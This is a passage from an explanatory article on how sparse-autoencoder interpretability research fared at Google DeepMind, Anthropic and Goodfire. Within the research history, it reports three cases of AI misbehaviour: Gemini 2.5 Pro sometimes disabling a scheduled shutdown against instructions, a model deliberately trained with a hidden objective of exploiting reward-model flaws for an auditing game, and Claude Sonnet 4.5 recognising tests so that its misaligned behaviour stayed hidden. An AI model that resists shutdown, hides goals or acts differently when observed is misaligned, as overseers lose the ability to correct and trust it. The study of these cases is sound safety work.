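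Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations. It isn't known whether they include rejected applicants. MATS is working on its own new impact analysis, which could already include everyone who applied during the SAE boom, since they had all passed the 18-month mark by the end of 2025.

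## What happened to sparse autoencoders inside the employers

Former fellows went to work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Goodfire, and all three companies invested in SAEs, but the method has not become as central as many of its supporters hoped. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025, Anthropic uses SAEs as one tool among several, and researchers at Goodfire now argue that people can interpret a model's own neurons instead. Former fellows helped produce some of the strongest evidence against SAEs.

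### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024, included some with up to a million latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. This let outside researchers use SAEs to study a fairly large model without paying to train them. But nobody has a list of a model's true features, so neither Google DeepMind nor the outside researchers could check directly how many of the latents matched true features.

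Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a practical task on which SAEs ought to help. They hoped interpretability would eventually show whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims, and reasoned that a method making progress toward this should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those that users hide inside a jailbreak. Arthur Conmy worked on the detection experiments and Callum McDougall on adapting the SAEs to chats.

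A detector can do well in training by learning coincidences that don't hold in other data. The team expected SAEs to reduce this problem. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up many faint coincidences at once. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents, and if those match real concepts, such as danger or violence, it should be less likely to rely on coincidences.

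The researchers took harmless requests from one public dataset and harmful ones from another, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also wrote prompts that only sounded harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. This gave them 4,046 prompts for training the probes and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training set.

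They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

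The SAEs might have failed because Gemma Scope's training data contained no real replies from the chat model. The team trained SAEs on chats, but this closed only about half of the gap. Starting from the existing SAEs worked about as well as training new ones from scratch.

Another experiment showed that choosing better latents would not have been enough, because the SAE had lost useful information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. With the Gemma Scope SAE, this probe scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. The ordinary probe misranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs of unfamiliar prompts, while the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one in twenty.

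SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its own data. One of the best latents for telling the two datasets apart responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. SAEs therefore deserve some credit for the linear probe's result, even though it counted against them, because the probe might otherwise have learned to look for question marks.

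McDougall also pointed out a flaw in the usual way of scoring interpretability, which averages over all latents and so counts rare and common ones equally. Suppose an SAE for activations of 1,000 numbers has 10,000 latents, of which 9,000 each respond to one pair of words and the other 1,000 are unreadable but do all the reconstruction. This SAE would be scored as 90% readable. But if each word-pair latent is active on one token in 10,000 and each unreadable one on half of all tokens, readable latents make up less than 0.2% of the activity. McDougall recommended also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

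### A wider comparison

At about the same time, Josh Engels's fellowship paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and statements that follow logically from others. The team mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the central tests on a Llama model.

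To build an SAE probe, the researchers found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on them. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

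They imagined two researchers, one with the five ordinary methods and one who also had SAE probes. Each picks the method that scores best on validation data, then tries it on test data. An extra method can make the final result worse, because it may score best on the validation data by luck. When there was plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

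The authors had expected that. SAEs should be most useful when data is poor, so the team also created four difficult conditions.

| Condition | How the team created it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Ordinary methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Ordinary methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against an SAE probe |
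| Unfamiliar data | Eight test sets with changes such as another language | Logistic regression against an SAE probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation data was a misleading basis for choosing a method, so the team compared one probe of each kind directly. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, even though the imaginary researcher often chose SAE probes in the first two, on as many as 40 datasets.

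The paper is stronger evidence than Google DeepMind's test because it covers many more tasks. But it covers only one use of SAEs, training classifiers, and mostly tests probes that look at a single token.

### The decision and an objection from Anthropic

Smith and colleagues wrote that their result alone would not have changed their plans. Other teams had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering it. Researchers had also found faults such as feature absorption, and the clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks. The team therefore made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. It planned to study differences between models, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

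The researchers still wanted people to work on SAEs, but on their known faults instead of on better scores for sparsity and reconstruction. They gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They also admitted that they no longer knew whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The model might not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few simple concepts, and an SAE might represent misleading cues as neatly as real ones.

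Sam Marks, the former fellow who now leads a team at Anthropic, thought the test provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that an SAE could split activations completely into readable parts and still give no advantage on it. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts. He also objected to counting linear probes as a rival interpretability method, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works.

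Marks would have preferred a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, but with an AI model reading the latents. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" and then do so after a change of language. The AI ranked eight latents by relevance, putting one for living rooms first and one for laboratory materials last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024. It raised the AUC by 0.052 on another task, but the third needed all eight latents. The two gains suggest that Marks's idea has merit, but three tasks are too few to show that the approach works in general.

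Marks also had a more ambitious use in mind. If a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies has learned to rely on gender, a researcher can find the latents about gender and switch them off without any examples labelled by gender. Few other methods can do this. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made the demonstration less impressive. Marks accepted this, but still expected cases where people could not collect better data or edit the text.

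The Google DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if a probe can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. It would have been acceptable for the SAEs to do slightly worse than the probe, but a wide gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts.

Researchers disagreed partly because they had hoped for different things from SAEs. Some had wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which they could search for dangerous ones. Marks had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping similar activations, so he had less reason to be disappointed. His view fits the evidence better, but it gives companies less reason to spend large sums on SAEs.

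### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced a broader change called pragmatic interpretability. The team had given up trying to explain everything a network does. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't use the model's internals.

In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown, even when the prompt asked it not to. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, without needing to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first,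 Gemini always complied.

SAEs were still useful under this approach, mainly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers had used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. But a researcher who already knew what to look for would usually do better to collect examples and train a probe.

The team also recommended time limits for open-ended work, and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Nanda also uses a two-week sprint to choose his fellows. Under a rule like this, researchers would have questioned many small SAE variants much sooner, since they could rarely show that a variant let anyone do something new.

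One commenter objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. He thought much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve its central problem. Another critic had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He blamed the research community for being too willing to follow a few admired people.

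Nanda and his colleagues conceded that they might miss breakthroughs this way. But they argued that researchers are drawn to basic science anyway, so one more person would usually do more good on a practical problem. This is a reasonable argument about where the next researcher should go, but it would fail if everyone followed it. It also depends on choosing good tasks, which Marks thought the field had done badly.

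Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, after its interpretability team had stopped treating better SAEs as a main research goal. McDougall, who had worked on the discouraging tests in March, led the technical paper, and the new SAEs used the Matryoshka training his team had praised. The release is consistent with the team's change in priorities. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so if they are mostly useful for exploring a model, it makes sense for one company to train them once and share them with everyone.

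### From SAEs to circuits at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers looked for features, but they also wanted to know how a model gets from one feature to the next. An SAE can't show this, so they turned to transcoders, an idea MATS fellows had already tested.

Using a separate transcoder for each layer makes a diagram of the model's computation hard to read. Suppose a model recognises a place name in layer 5 and strengthens that signal in layers 6, 7 and 8. Each layer's transcoder may need its own latent for the place name, so the diagram shows four nearly identical steps. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can read the signal in layer 5 and contribute to the output of all four layers, so the diagram needs only one step. Anthropic used this design to draw the graphs it published in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025.

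The method still has some of the problems of SAEs. The latents miss part of what the model computes, and the graphs are so large that researchers have to prune them and sometimes group latents by hand. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders and doubted that any SAE-based method would transform interpretability soon.

Anthropic reported a more practical use of SAEs in the same month. Marks and his co-authors trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: trying to exploit flaws it had learned about in the automated scoring systems that companies use in training. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three discovered it, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find it.

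This was a fairer test of discovery than the work on probes, because the investigators didn't know what to look for. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text with a similar meaning to a query, was a good alternative in this game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised.

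Anthropic also had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, largely because it could tell when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team, which had built SAEs and circuit graphs, found a direction in the activations for this awareness. When the team subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team did not need an SAE for this. According to Nanda's team, SAEs did no better here than an ordinary steering direction made from contrasting examples.

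Anthropic's June 2026 update describes where its staff do use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They start with a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and use the SAE to look for important latents, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They do much of the remaining work with other tools. For example, they can use a latent as a probe to monitor other conversations, or use a graph to trace what caused it to activate.

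Turn-averaged SAEs give researchers far less to read. With 100 latents active per token, an ordinary SAE produces 50,000 values for a 500-token reply, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same sparsity produces 100. In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents are about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent is about wrong answers to number puzzles. The improvement held for messages 150 times as long as the average training message.

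Knowing that an answer is wrong is much more useful to an auditor than knowing that it contains digits. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But the company evidently still finds SAEs useful enough to have its fellows improve them.

### Would random latents do as well?

In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, who mostly worked at Russian institutions, raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first trained four leading SAE designs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from largely the wrong features.

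This contrasts sharply with Conjecture's 2022 report, in which an SAE recovered almost all the features in simple artificial data. The best existing design also scored 0.88 on David Chanin's benchmark, although that score measures something slightly different. How well SAEs do on artificial data evidently depends on how researchers make the data, and nobody knows which version is most like a real language model. The 7% to 9% figure shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the features, but it doesn't show that SAEs miss more than 90% of the features in Claude or Gemma.

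The second part of the paper avoids this difficulty by using real activations. The team made SAEs in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were restricted to random values. If ordinary SAEs succeed because training finds the model's features, these restricted versions should do much worse.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
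| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Random latents did almost as well as trained ones. Their interpretability scores were possibly this high because activations already contain a lot of structure. Even a random direction may respond most strongly to texts that have something in common, which a language model can usually describe. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Many fellows had relied on such tests, and a claim that 80% of latents are interpretable means much less if nobody has checked how many random ones would pass. The experiments in which Connor Kissane and his colleagues used latents to predict a model's behaviour are more convincing, because the team confirmed the predictions without SAEs.

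### Goodfire returns to neurons

When Goodfire released its first product in September 2024, it called SAEs the most successful models of their kind for interpreting AI. By early 2026, two of its founders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, were describing a move away from SAEs in the podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*. They had become more interested in the geometric shapes that related concepts form in a model's activations.

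In October 2026, their colleague Nick Cammarata questioned whether the field had needed SAEs at all. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but when Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

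He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with a single function that later broadened. A neuron that detected the letters "iy", for instance, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

For language models, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of these units had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. A 2023 project he had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single function. The second choice matters a great deal because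 almost any two topics are related if the category is broad enough.

If he is right, researchers could study a network without first training an expensive SAE that loses part of the information. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays replies from *MIT Technology Review* by researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly.

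All three responded to the essay before Goodfire published its technical results. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported those results on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Someone trying to explain what the model does with one token could therefore ignore most of its neurons.

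The team also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is much better evidence than Cammarata's own judgement, so it partly answers Potts. It doesn't answer Hilton, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

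The 2.9% figure also comes from one unusual model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs to stay within the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire had kept. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one block of neurons untouched because the model uses it for every token. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

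Someone would still have to explain hundreds of thousands of neurons per token in a model that is small by current standards. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether the descriptions would hold for text such as jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns the model had never seen. These are the cases where people most need to know what a model is doing.

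Other work still supports a return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computations as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits. In work from Anthropic's fellowship, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

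As an Anthropic fellow, Jasmine Shone worked with Lisa Dunlap on *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers, so neurons have not solved that problem. But unlike SAEs, neurons are already part of the model and don't need to be trained separately.

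### What lasted at each company

At Google DeepMind, researchers kept testing SAEs after dropping the plan to perfect them. Smith and colleagues had been surprised by how well linear probes worked and suggested using them for monitoring the best models in a way that takes little compute. Conmy and Engels later worked on probes for Gemini. They were thus useful to the company partly because they were willing to give up a method they knew well. Not all of this can be credited to the fellowships, since the March tests had two lead authors and neither is known to have been a fellow.

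At Goodfire, the people and some of their techniques remained. McGrath, who helped build the company's first SAE, is also an author of the paper on neurons. That paper's first author, Curt Tigges, came from Decode Research, which Joseph Bloom had co-founded. Tigges and his colleagues checked their descriptions of neurons with a version of the automated scoring procedure that Hoagy Cunningham's team had applied to SAE latents in 2023. Cunningham's team had taken the procedure from Cammarata's project at OpenAI, where it was designed for neurons.

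Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though in a smaller role, even after Cunningham moved on to jailbreak detectors that don't use them. Its fellows aren't committed to SAEs either. Fellows in the programme developed a new kind of SAE in June 2026 and argued for studying neurons in November.
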